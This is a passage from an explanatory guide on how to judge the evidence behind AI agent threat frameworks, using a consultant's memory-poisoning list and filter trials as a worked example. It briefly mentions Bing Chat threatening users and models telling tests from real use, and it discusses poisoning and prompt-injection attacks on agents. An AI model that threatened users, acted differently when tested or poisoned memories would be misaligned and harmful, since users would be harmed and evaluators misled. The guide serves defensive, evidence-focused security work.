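To test the list, the consultant could give every team STRIDE and give half of them, chosen at random, the twelve threats as well. All the teams would get the same diagram, assumptions and time limit. If the teams with the list don't have higher recall in a large enough trial, the consultant has to give up the claim.

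If recall varies between teams as much as it did in the first two years of the newspaper study, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the consultant needs about 45 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-point improvement. Fewer teams would be needed if every team first analysed a different system with plain STRIDE and the consultant adjusted the results for those first scores. If teams' scores on the two analyses correlate at 0.6, about 28 teams per group would be enough.

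Few independent authors can recruit even that many. With five teams in each group, the 95 percent interval would extend about 36 points either side of the observed difference, so the trial could miss a large benefit or fail to rule out harm. The trial would still be worth running if the consultant published the diagram, the reference list and the threats each team found, because others could then repeat it and combine the results.

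## What peer review and adoption add to credibility

A consultant who has tested the framework in these ways still has to choose where to publish the results. The choice matters because readers often take a journal's name, or a long list of companies that use a framework, as a sign that someone has checked its claims. Reviewers and users sometimes do check them, but they look at very different things, and many never see the data.

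### Six routes to publication

The times in this table are rough, and individual cases vary widely.

| Route | Who checks | What they check | Time | What usually stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | An endorser and volunteer moderators | Whether the work is scientific and on topic | Days to weeks | Whether the claims are true |
| Workshop | Two or three researchers | Whether the idea is plausible and worth discussing | One to two months | Data and code |
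| Academic conference or journal | Three or more specialists | Originality, method and importance | Three months to over a year | Whether the results recur |
| Industry conference | A board of practitioners | Whether a proposed talk is new and useful | One to three months | The finished talk and its data |
| Public comment at a standards body | Anyone who chooses to comment | Wording, cost and conflicts with other standards | Months for comments, often years for the standard | Anything no commenter examines |
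| Commissioned review | Reviewers chosen by the author or publisher | Whatever the publisher asks them to check | Weeks to months | Everything outside those instructions |

Workshops are small meetings, often attached to a conference, that accept short or unfinished papers. They are probably the consultant's quickest way to hear from researchers who know the literature. The board of an industry conference knows more about live systems, but it chooses talks mainly from written proposals and has to consider what will attract an audience.

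When a standards body publishes a draft for public comment, companies that will have to follow the standard have a strong reason to read it closely. If the draft required a memory filter, a company might object that the filter would cost too much. That objection is useful, but it isn't evidence about whether the filter works. If nobody comments on a threat, it may be because nobody examined it.

The main academic security conferences review papers in several stages. *Unveiling the Sentinels* (2023) describes how the four leading ones worked at the time. Two had two submission cycles a year and the other two had three. Reviewing was double-blind, so authors and reviewers didn't know each other's names, and papers that survived the first round got more reviewers. At USENIX Security, one of the four, reviewers could reject a paper, accept it, or accept it on condition that the authors made changes.

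Double-blind review helps authors without a university affiliation, although reviewers can easily identify a consultant who has already promoted the framework online. Conditional acceptance also helps, because a reviewer can require the consultant to test a filter against an adaptive attacker before the paper is accepted, whereas a reader of a blog post can only request the test.

### Reviews commissioned by a publisher

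Research institutes often arrange their own reviews. RAND (2024) did this for a report on protecting the weights of advanced AI models (the learned numbers that contain a model's abilities) from theft. The report names two peer reviewers, one from RAND and one from another think tank.

The report draws heavily on interviews with 32 experts, and it gives a rule for deciding which methods of attack to include. The researchers listed an attack if it met any of these conditions:

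- They found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world.
- Most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely.
- Several experts testified that real cases existed but that the evidence wasn't public.

The consultant could adopt this rule and should then state which condition each threat met. Outside readers can check whether a threat met the first condition, but they have to trust the experts on the other two.

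RAND's experts also estimated which attackers could carry out each attack. They saw draft scores, suggested changes and discussed them at workshops, but most commented on only a minority of the attacks. The published scores are rough averages of their opinions. Two reviewers can judge whether this procedure was sensible without knowing whether the scores are right. RAND also states that not every expert supports every conclusion, so the 18 people named in its acknowledgements don't necessarily endorse the whole report.

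A publisher who chooses the reviewers can choose friendly ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose authors had financial or institutional interests in its subject, describes a partial remedy. RAND's reviewers had to disclose their own conflicts of interest and received a full statement of the authors' conflicts before they began. They then had to judge whether the method could have favoured the authors' interests and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. A consultant who sells memory filters should ask the reviewers of their framework to judge the same two things.

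### What arXiv requires now

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review. The main preprint site in computing is arXiv, which has tightened its rules several times since 2025.

Until January 2026, a first-time author could usually post to arXiv with an email address from a university or research institution. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since 21 January first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Anyone who has already posted in the same section is exempt. The chair of arXiv's editorial council said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish, much of which is AI-generated.

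Endorsers on arXiv judge whether the author and the topic belong on the site. They must have posted a certain number of papers in the subject during the past five years, and they should know the author or look at the paper. arXiv tells them that endorsement isn't peer review, and it doesn't expect them to read the paper in detail or verify its results.

The 2025 change affects frameworks more directly. arXiv's computer science category now accepts review articles, which survey other people's work, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reports that authors must supply proof of acceptance and that ordinary research papers are unaffected. arXiv's list of accepted content had never included either review articles or position papers, but moderators used to admit them at their discretion. They stopped after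 AI tools made it easy to produce surveys that were little more than annotated bibliographies.

If the consultant lists twelve threats and argues for them from experience, a moderator could well treat the document as a position paper. A report of the filter experiment, with its 800 attack attempts, is ordinary research and needs only an endorsement. arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* also distinguishes opinion pieces, presentation slides and proposals for future research from the work arXiv typically accepts.

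Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited how many papers each person can submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap and says that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, authors may submit up to two papers a month and have up to three under review at once. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that a few authors who submit many poor papers have delayed good ones by days or weeks.

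arXiv also punishes some kinds of carelessness. ETV Bharat (2026) reports a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or leftover chatbot text. After the ban, a journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will. This should catch a consultant who never read the chatbot's draft, but not one who carefully edited a false claim.

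A framework's presence on arXiv is weak evidence in its favour. Its absence is hardly evidence against it, because the author may not know anyone who can endorse it, or may have written a kind of paper that arXiv won't take before peer review.

### How consistent reviewers are

Soneji and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experienced reviewers of computer security papers. The study's title quotes one reviewer's verdict on the system, "Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system". The reviewers looked for similar qualities in a paper, such as novelty, but had no shared way of measuring them, so whether a paper is accepted depends partly on who reviews it. Interviews are good evidence of how reviewers see their work, but not of how often they make the wrong decision.

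*The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) is much harsher. Its author, who has overseen reviews for leading computing conferences, claims that most committee members aren't qualified for the job. One complaint is that reviewers criticise papers for relying on simulation in a field that widely accepts it. The paper offers one person's experience and no count of bad reviews, so it can't support a claim about most reviewers.

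Its explanation of how decisions go wrong is more persuasive. Conferences receive more sound papers than they accept, so reviewers have to choose between them by significance, and a rival can vote against a paper without finding any error in it. This would be a problem for the consultant if a careful trial showed that the list of threats made no difference. Reviewers could easily find such a trial unexciting, though it would be valuable to anyone thinking of adopting the list.

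NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how consistently its reviewers decide which papers to accept. In 2014, two committees separately judged the same 166 papers and disagreed on 43 of them, or 26 percent. In a repeat of the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23 percent of 882 papers. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

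Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement used earlier for threat categories, puts the 2021 result in perspective:

1. The committees agreed on 77 percent of papers.
2. Each accepted about 23 percent, so they would have agreed on 0.23² + 0.77² = 64.6 percent by chance.
3. Kappa is (0.77 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646) = 0.35.

That is lower than the 0.57 for the two raters who sorted the consultant's memory attacks, but the decisions still contain some information. The second committee accepted about 23 percent of all papers and about 50 percent of those the first had accepted. So acceptance should raise a reader's opinion of a paper somewhat, and one rejection shouldn't lower it by much. Security conferences may be more or less consistent than NeurIPS.

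Reviewers could also agree with each other and still be wrong. In a 2021 follow-up of the 2014 papers, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores for accepted papers and how often those papers were later cited. Citations measure attention, though, and a paper with a serious error can still be cited often.

Better evidence about errors comes from Arp and colleagues and from Evertz and colleagues, who found faults in every paper they examined. All those papers had passed peer review at leading conferences. We don't know how many faults the reviewers caught, and peer review may have improved these papers a great deal. But a reader can't assume that an accepted paper used an adaptive attacker, or even that it identified the model it tested.

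### Artifact evaluation

In ordinary peer review, reviewers read a description of an experiment. In artifact evaluation, a separate committee examines the code, data and instructions behind it, which researchers call artifacts. The process usually starts after a conference has accepted the paper, and authors have often been free to skip it. Evaluators ask roughly three things:

- Can other people obtain the artifact?
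- Does the code run and do what the paper describes?
- Does running it produce the paper's main results?

A paper can earn a badge for each. The third tests reproducibility, which means getting the same result from the same code and data. Reproducibility is a weaker test than replication, in which other researchers collect new data or write their own code.

Evaluators of the example framework could download the two raters' labels and recalculate the kappa of 0.57 in a few minutes. They could also rerun the filter experiment, though they might not be able to if the company behind the model has withdrawn or changed it. If the consultant had tested the filter only against attacks written before the filter existed, the evaluators would still reproduce the impressive 5 percent success rate and award the badge, because they check the consultant's calculation and not the choice of test.

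Olszewski and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 750 papers on machine learning and security, published at leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. They found no statistically significant difference in how often artifacts were available before and after the conferences introduced evaluation committees. But across three years of results, evaluated artifacts worked more often than unevaluated ones.

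The committees may be responsible for this, because evaluators report broken instructions and authors fix them. But authors who volunteer for evaluation are probably more careful to begin with, so their code might have worked anyway. To separate the two effects, a conference could evaluate a random half of the volunteers' artifacts and later have outsiders try to run all of them.

Most practitioner frameworks come with no supporting material beyond the document. An author who has no conference to review the work can still publish the incident records, the instructions given to raters and the scripts, then pay a stranger to reproduce the figures. Readers would learn more from a day of this work than from a page of endorsements.

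### Downloads, members and sponsors

Authors without reviewers may be tempted to cite popularity as evidence of credibility instead. In September 2026 OWASP announced that the new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications had passed 10,000 downloads in 48 hours, and that its generative AI project had more than 30,000 members.

The download figure measures interest in the list. Two days is enough time to read it, but not to use it on a system and find out whether it helped. The announcement specifies that the membership figure counts LinkedIn members, so it also needs some care, because following a project there takes one click. According to OWASP, hundreds of experts contributed to the edition.

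The same announcement named four commercial sponsors, F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. There is no evidence that any of them changed the ranking, but many of the companies involved sell products for the threats on the list, so they have a reason to emphasise the entries that suit them. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, describes excessive agency as the risk on which the experts and the incident records agree most clearly. Invicti, another vendor, said the same of sensitive information disclosure. Anyone could check which of them is right if they had the vote totals and incident counts.

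Adoption also depends on what else is available. Evoke Security's chief executive recalls that when he started looking into agent security, OWASP's research was "one of the only resources that existed". If a framework has no alternatives, its adoption doesn't show that users compared it with others and preferred it.

Still, adoption is good evidence that people can use a framework's vocabulary. If testers at one company write "prompt injection" in their reports and developers at another understand what to fix, the term is useful. But this isn't evidence that the framework ranks threats correctly, because the term would be just as useful if prompt injection were the tenth most harmful threat instead of the first. Two companies may also use "excessive agency" for different problems for years without noticing, though an agreement test would quickly reveal the difference.

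### Companies that contribute evidence

MITRE's ATLAS shows how adopters can improve a framework as well as use it. Cunningham and Dotter name 16 organisations that contributed through the Secure AI project, which began in 2024. The contributors include five banks, a hospital operator, Microsoft and several security vendors. The project helped MITRE add or update more than 45 techniques and subtechniques, 10 defences and 20 case studies.

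Banks and hospitals see attacks that never reach a public database, so a case study based on one of these attacks adds evidence that no outside reviewer could supply. They also pay for their own defences, which gives them a reason to object when a catalogue exaggerates a threat. Vendors see attacks on many customers but have less reason to object. Readers need to know what a contributor provided for each entry, because "developed with JPMorganChase" could mean that the entry draws on an incident at the bank or that someone from the bank attended a meeting.

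Secure AI also developed ways for companies to simulate attacks on their own systems, starting with prompt injection against chatbots. MITRE plans to release the code. Releasing it would add more to the catalogue's credibility than 16 more members would, because a company could run the attack and find that it fails.

A respected organisation's name can also appear on work it hasn't reviewed. In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, which had published MAESTRO on its blog, issued a note marked as AI-assisted and not officially reviewed. That label properly informs readers of the note, but people tend to drop such labels when they cite a document. If a vendor's slide attributed a figure to "the Cloud Security Alliance", the audience would assume that the Alliance's experts had checked it.

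### Circular citation

Citations can make a single observation look like many. Suppose a consultant's framework calls memory poisoning "the leading threat to AI agents", based on experience with four clients. A vendor repeats this in a white paper and cites the consultant, and an industry group then cites the vendor. In the framework's second edition, the consultant cites both as independent confirmation, although the only evidence is still the experience with those four clients.

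Repeated coverage of a test adds no evidence beyond the test result itself. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then learns of a test result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability that the claim is true rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80 percent. A second, independent test with the same result would raise it to 16 ÷ (16 + 1), or 94 percent. Ten articles about the first test should leave it at 80 percent.

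Real cases are usually less obvious, such as the two websites that relied on the same Microsoft report about attacks on AI memory. Similarly, anyone who repeated the Coalition for Secure AI's description of OWASP's list would have wrongly described the 2023 edition as based on data.

Language models add a new way for agreement to be circular. An author who asks a chatbot to check a threat list is partly asking for a summary of its training data, which probably includes OWASP's list and many articles based on it. If the chatbot also ranks prompt injection first, it may only be repeating OWASP's ranking.

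A reader can break a citation loop by following each citation back to the first person who observed something, and counting the observations instead of the documents. This is tedious for a whole framework but manageable for the two or three claims that a decision depends on. Authors can help by citing the original test or incident, even when a better-known organisation has repeated the finding.

### Why mapping is not validation

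Many frameworks include a mapping, a table that links their entries to those in other frameworks. OWASP's 2026 list has mappings to MITRE ATLAS, material from the US standards agency NIST, a catalogue of software weaknesses called CWE, and OWASP's own list for AI agents. A company that organises its work around ATLAS can use the mapping to find the relevant OWASP entries. But a mapping shows only that two entries resemble each other, and both could be wrong about how common or serious the threat is.

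Grofsky (2025) treats mapping as a measure of success. For a doctoral project, Grofsky built AegisShield, a tool that uses a language model to write STRIDE threats for a system and link each one to a technique in ATT&CK. The abstract reports "a statistically validated 85.4% success rate" for the mapping. The tool produces a mapping as follows:

1. The model writes a threat and three keywords to describe it.
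2. The tool searches the names and descriptions of ATT&CK's techniques for those keywords and retrieves up to 25.
3. The model considers the type of system, its industry and similar details, and picks one technique.

AegisShield generated 8,100 threats for 15 systems that other researchers had analysed in published case studies, and mapped 6,921 of them, or 85.4 percent, to a technique. This figure counts every threat that received a technique, whether or not the technique was correct. If analysts checked a random sample of these mappings and agreed with 60 percent of them, the rate of correct mapping would be 0.854 × 0.60, or 51 percent.

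The statistical test doesn't solve this. It compares the rate with a benchmark of 80 percent, which Grofsky took from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a small share of causes often produces most of the effects. That principle is no reason to think a tool with 80 percent of its threats mapped is accurate. The test also treats the 8,100 threats as independent, although they came from the same 15 systems.

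A mapping can fail for reasons unrelated to whether a threat is real. In one unmapped threat, an attacker alters messages on their way to a connected device and so changes what the device does. This attack is plausible, but the model's keywords were too general for the search. Repudiation threats had the lowest mapping rate, 73.5 percent, partly because ATT&CK lists what attackers do, and a user who denies having opened a file may not be using any attack technique.

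A false threat can easily map to an ATT&CK entry. Suppose the consultant's list warned that attackers would poison an agent's memory by email, but the agent had no access to email. The keyword "email" could still lead the tool to the entry on phishing. In 93 cases, the model invented a technique identifier. Grofsky caught these and counted them as unmapped, but a real identifier attached to the wrong threat is much harder to detect.

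A control group would make the mapping rate more informative. Someone could write 100 threats that are impossible for the systems being assessed, mix them with 100 that experts have confirmed, and run all 200 through the tool. Mapping would be some evidence that a threat is real if the tool mapped 95 of the confirmed threats and 10 of the impossible ones to a technique, but almost no evidence if it mapped 88 and 83.

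Grofsky's other test comes closer to validation, because it compares AegisShield's threats with 243 that researchers wrote for the same 15 systems. A program scored how similar each pair was in meaning, with 1 for identical. The average was 0.51, below the 0.7 that Grofsky set as the threshold for a close match. A low average is unsurprising, since many pairs would describe different threats even if the tool were perfect.

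However, the rule for success was very lenient. AegisShield analysed each system 30 times, and a run passed if at least one of its threats scored at least 0.7 against any of the researchers' threats. For 14 of the 15 systems, significantly more than half of the runs passed. A run could pass with one good match and miss every other threat the researchers had found, so recall would have been a better measure. Because the case studies were already published, the language model may also have been trained on some of them.

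### When wide use exposes errors

Supporters of practitioner frameworks can reply that thousands of users will find mistakes faster than three reviewers, and this is often true. If three reviewers each have a 30 percent chance of noticing an error, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one of them will find it (1 − 0.7³). If a framework has 10,000 users, and 10 percent of them notice the same error and a tenth of those report it, the author will get about 100 reports.

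The chance of a report falls quickly when an error is hard to see. If only 1 percent of users notice it and 1 percent of those report it, the chance of at least one report is 63 percent, slightly lower than the chance that the three reviewers catch it. If the error has no visible effect, extra users don't help. The image-cropping tool described earlier had many users, but its flaw went unnoticed for years.

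Wide use therefore exposes the faults in a framework that users can notice, but it is poor at revealing missing threats or wrong likelihood scores. A developer who can't tell two categories apart knows it immediately, as does a team whose filter rejects 8 percent of genuine notes. But a team that overlooks a threat because the framework omits it usually won't notice, just as the students who used STRIDE seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Users also can't tell from their own experience that a likelihood score is wrong, because most of them will never suffer the attack whether the score is 2 or 4. Hundreds of millions of people followed password rules without discovering that the prediction behind them was wrong.

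Users' complaints also have to reach someone who will act on them. Rich Harang published detailed criticisms of OWASP's 2025 list, which is what this reply predicts. The 2026 edition still has two of the entries he criticised, on poisoning and on vectors and embeddings, under the same names. OWASP may have rewritten their contents or had good reasons to keep them. A public record of each criticism and the project's response would show which.

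An author can seek credibility from both users and reviewers. *Community-driven reviewing and validation of publications* (2014) proposed that researchers discuss papers openly before a small committee rules out those with clearly wrong or unreproducible results. Authors could defend unusual ideas in public, and specialists would then focus on the problems raised there. The consultant could do something similar on a small budget by opening a public list of reported errors for three months, then paying two specialists to examine the disputed entries and the parts that users can't check, such as the likelihood scores.

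## Deciding how much evidence each use requires

People will use the consultant's framework long before anyone has finished testing it. Whether they should use it that early depends on the purpose. A wrong entry might waste ten minutes in a meeting, while the same entry in a regulation might cost thousands of companies money every year.

Health services already match evidence to use. In its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*, NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England, asks for evidence of performance relevant to a technology's purpose and of economic impact relative to the financial risk. In the first version, which Healthcare Economist reported on in 2018, the level of evidence rose with the risk to the patient. Tools that diagnosed or treated people needed at least a high-quality experimental or near-experimental study comparing patients' outcomes.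 The current version has 21 standards, nine of which concern design, and NICE's *Section C* exempts the lowest tier of technologies from three of those nine.

An author can treat a threat framework in the same way. Of the seven kinds of claim it can make, each use depends on only a few:

| Use | Claims that must hold | Enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a design discussion | The terms are clear and the attacks are plausible | A step-by-step account of how each attack could work |
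| Setting a team's priorities | The top threats are likelier or more harmful than the rest | A grade for each threat, and an order that survives small changes to the scores |
| Buying a product | The control works on a system like the buyer's, and the harm is likely enough to justify the price | A test with and without the control, including adaptive attackers, and a rough estimate of the buyer's own risk |
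| Writing a mandatory rule | The control prevents more harm than it costs across the companies that must use it | Independent tests on several kinds of system, and incident data from companies with and without the control |

### Discussions and priorities

A false alarm in a design discussion costs little. If five engineers at £60 an hour spend ten minutes on the deletion threat before noticing that their agent can't delete notes, the mistake costs £50. A threat missing from the list does no extra damage if the team would have overlooked it anyway, but it can do a lot of harm if the team stops looking for threats after the twelfth. Someone who helped write OWASP's 2007 list for web applications told Pivot Point Security (2020) that he put a notice at the front saying it wasn't a standard. People adopted it as one anyway, because with only ten items they "think, 'That's all I need to do.'"

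Conjecture is therefore good enough for a discussion, provided the author labels it and doesn't claim full coverage. OWASP did this in its 2025 list for web applications. According to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, lead author Tanya Janca said the team had no data showing that AI-generated code causes significantly more risk than human-written code. They added a section on it based on professional experience and community feedback. She advised reading and understanding such code before using it, which is sensible whether or not the suspicion is right.

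When a team sets priorities, a false alarm takes time away from other threats. A month spent on promotional notes, for example, leaves a month less for the theft of medical notes. If the team underrates a threat, it stays exposed to that threat until it next reviews its plans. But the team needs only the right order, and only where the order affects its work. If it has time for three threats and the same three come top under every plausible set of scores, it doesn't need to find out whether one of them deserves a 3 or a 4. If two threats are close for third place, the team should try both attacks on its own agent, because an afternoon of testing may settle the order better than any published ranking.

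### What a control has to achieve

A buyer needs stronger evidence than a team choosing what to work on. OWASP recommends its list of web risks for raising awareness but calls it the "bare minimum" for writing code or supporting a tool. Vendors should use OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, which has testable requirements. OWASP also discourages vendors from claiming full coverage of the list, because tools cannot detect some of the risks, such as insecure design. A buyer should be equally sceptical of a claim that a filter "protects against all twelve threats".

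Suppose the filter costs £20,000 a year and a successful poisoning attack would cost the company £500,000. The filter pays for itself if:

reduction in yearly probability × £500,000 > £20,000

The reduction must therefore exceed 20,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Lowering the probability from 10 to 5 percent is worth the money. A company with a yearly risk below 4 percent, such as 3 percent, shouldn't buy the filter even if it would lower that risk to zero.

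This is a break-even analysis, which IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* defines as estimating the threshold at which a policy's costs equal its benefits. The buyer doesn't need an exact probability, only a good reason to think that the true figure is on one side of the threshold. The lexicon gives the example of a security policy that would have been worth its cost only if it made an attack at least a hundred times less likely. Decision makers doubted that it would and rejected the policy.

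The consultant's test results suggest the filter is a poor purchase. It reduced the success rate of adapted attacks from 59 to 45 percent. If each attacker tries once, that removes about 24 percent of the risk, so the filter pays for itself only if the company's yearly risk is at least 17 percent (4 ÷ 0.24). An attacker who makes five independent attempts gets through 95 percent of the time with the filter and 99 percent without it. Even a company certain to face such an attacker every year would reduce its risk by only 3.9 points, just short of the 4 needed to break even. A seller could put the required yearly risk at only 4.4 percent by using the attacks written before the filter existed, whose success rate fell from 60 to 5 percent.

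These figures also leave out the cost of rejecting genuine notes. If reviewing the rejected notes takes £10,000 of staff time a year, the threshold rises to 6 points.

A cheap control needs far less evidence. Suppose that showing users a notice whenever the agent saves a memory costs £500 a year. The notice is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by 0.1 points. A team might think there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the threat applies to its agent, and that the notice would lower the risk by 2 points if it does. The expected reduction is 0.2 points, worth £1,000, or twice the cost. The same guess would fall far short of justifying £20,000.

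The team can also switch the notice off after six months, having lost £250. A reversible decision requires less evidence, but only if someone does reverse it when the control proves useless. Forty such notices cost as much as the filter and would annoy users much more. Each cheap control should therefore end on a set date unless someone argues for keeping it.

### What a mandate adds

If a regulator made 5,000 companies buy the filter, they would spend £100 million a year. Suppose the filter lowers the yearly risk by 10 points at 500 companies whose agents read strangers' web pages, and by half a point at the other 4,500:

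| | Yearly cost | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 500 high-risk companies | £10 million | £25 million |
| 4,500 low-risk companies | £90 million | £11.25 million |
| All 5,000 | £100 million | £36.25 million |

A rule would be worthwhile for high-risk companies, but applying it to every company would waste nearly £64 million a year. The regulator can't distinguish these cases with a single test on one agent, so a mandate needs evidence from several kinds of company.

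The table leaves out a good argument for a mandate. Many harms from AI fall on people other than the company responsible, as the second *International AI Safety Report* points out (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If an attack that costs a hospital £500,000 also costs its patients £1.5 million, the filter is worth having once it lowers the risk by 1 point, but the hospital has no financial reason to buy it unless it lowers the risk by at least 4. Counting such losses would raise the total harm prevented to £145 million, which is more than the rule costs. The low-risk companies would still be spending £90 million to prevent £45 million of harm, so the narrower rule remains better.

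A mandate based on a false alarm is also hard to undo, as with the password rules that lasted about three decades. A larger example is the increase in US spending on domestic security, which totalled more than a trillion dollars in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* found that officials had apparently not applied standard risk and cost-benefit tests, had concentrated on worst cases, and had spent too much. But if a regulator misses a real threat, much of the harm may fall on patients and customers who never chose the agent and can't secure it.

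Authors should also expect people to use a framework for more than it was written for. OWASP (2017) acknowledged that its list of web application security risks, meant to raise awareness, had become the de facto standard for application security. People can turn a discussion aid into a requirement without anyone collecting the evidence a requirement needs.

### The dispute over acting early

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding too much evidence before regulating AI can delay protection and make the evidence harder to get. They regard evidence as indispensable but think the available evidence is biased towards what companies disclose and researchers can easily measure. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone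 wrong. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

They add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it isn't evidence that any particular AI threat is real.

Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food safety, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, including independent risk assessments,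 protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports. A compulsory memory filter would be closer to a substantive rule, since it limits what an agent may store, while a duty to report poisoned memories would be a process rule.

In February 2025, only one of the seven jurisdictions examined, the European Union, had enacted a requirement to report incidents. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that several jurisdictions had developed reporting frameworks, but too recently for anyone to know how useful they are.

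Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the possible harms, but give no figures. Process rules should also have to pass a cost test. If reporting costs each of the 5,000 companies £500 a year, the total is £2.5 million, a fortieth of the cost of the filter mandate. Their argument therefore holds in this case, but it would be weaker for a rule requiring an expensive outside audit of every small company.

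Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask how much risk a technology adds to what already exists. They call this marginal risk. Their subject is the misuse of large AI models that anyone can download, and their test, which builds on threat modeling, has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
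2. Describe the risk that exists without the new technology.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the technology adds risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded only that those six couldn't show an increase in risk on their own, not that they were wrong. The test doesn't always favour doing nothing. They judged the added risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open models to depict a particular person and had already harmed people this way. They judged it to be low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had tools and defenders could use the same models.

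The test is useful for the consultant's list. For example, an attacker might plant a false delivery address in the memory of a shop's agent. Fraudsters can already try to change an address by phone, so the shop may confirm every change by text message. If the agent's changes go through the same check, its memory adds little risk. If not, extending the check to the agent may be cheaper and more effective than a filter.

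Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of or weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Its results can also go out of date. Their judgement about software flaws assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. AISI has since watched a model complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network. This is a good reason to repeat the analysis, though it doesn't refute the judgement because the model wasn't open.

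The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 co-authors call for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", and Casper and colleagues would also allow delay for roughly that kind of policy. The two groups disagree more about what to do when evidence is missing because nobody outside a company can collect it. On this point, Casper and colleagues have the better argument. It is reasonable to ask a vendor for evidence that its filter works, since the vendor can run the test. But if patients have to show that a hospital's agent adds risk when only the hospital has the logs, the evidence will never be produced.

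### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society vulnerable if they wait. Secrecy and the difficulty of testing both contribute to the delay. Pre-release test results often fail to predict a model's behaviour after release, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

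*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but also that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable when the harm could be severe. It therefore proposes preparing for some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the capabilities they depend on.

Suppose the filter mandate costs £100 million a year, and the regulator thinks the filter is equally likely to prevent £300 million or £25 million of harm a year. Requiring it now has an expected net benefit of £62.5 million a year. A one-year trial costing £2 million would show which figure is right. The regulator could then require the filter only if the figure is £300 million, which raises the expected net benefit after the trial to £100 million a year.

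If the regulator can repeal the rule, it should impose it now and run the trial at the same time. If it can't, waiting for the trial is better for any rule expected to last three years or more. Over three years, the expected gain is £187.5 million from acting at once and £198 million from waiting. If the higher estimate of harm were £150 million instead of £300 million, requiring the filter at once would have an expected loss of £12.5 million a year, so the regulator should run the trial first whether or not it could repeal the rule.

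Giving a rule an expiry date is one way to make repeal realistic. Another option is to agree in advance what evidence will trigger a measure, as in some schemes described in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A regulator could require companies to report poisoned memories now, and require filters only if more than 1 in 100 agents of a certain type suffer a harmful attack within a year. This works only if companies report honestly and the harm builds slowly enough for the regulator to respond.

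### A status statement for an early framework

Because an author can't control who uses a framework, the document should make clear which uses its evidence supports, for example in a one-page status statement at the front. The statement should also disclose the author's interests specifically. Casper and colleagues criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing five authors' industry affiliations. Its publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note still didn't name them.

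The consultant's statement might read as follows, using the invented test results from earlier sections.

Version: 0.3, 7 October 2026. This version withdraws the claims that the list is complete and that no agent is secure without a filter.

Author's interests: The author advises companies on agent security and earns a fee for installing memory filters. The author paid for all the tests.

The list is suitable for design discussions. Teams may also use it to set priorities if they test their own agents. The evidence doesn't justify basing a purchase or a mandatory rule on the list.

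| Claim | Evidence so far | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Other people can apply the four categories | Two raters sorted 50 incidents, with a kappa of 0.57 | The new rule for separating planting from altering |
| Companies try to plant promotional notes | Microsoft found 50 prompts from 31 companies in 60 days | How many attempts worked |
| An attacker can plant a false record through chat alone | Researchers did so on test agents, less often when memories held genuine records | Agents in commercial use |
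| An attacker can get an agent to delete a genuine note | None | The whole claim |
| The scores put the threats in the right order | The author's judgement | Agreement between raters, and whether the scores forecast harm |
| The filter reduces poisoning | In 200 attempts per condition on one agent, success fell from 60 to 5 percent for old attacks and from 59 to 45 percent for adapted ones. The filter rejected 8 percent of genuine notes, above the author's limit of 5 | Other agents, more persistent attackers, and losses in real use |
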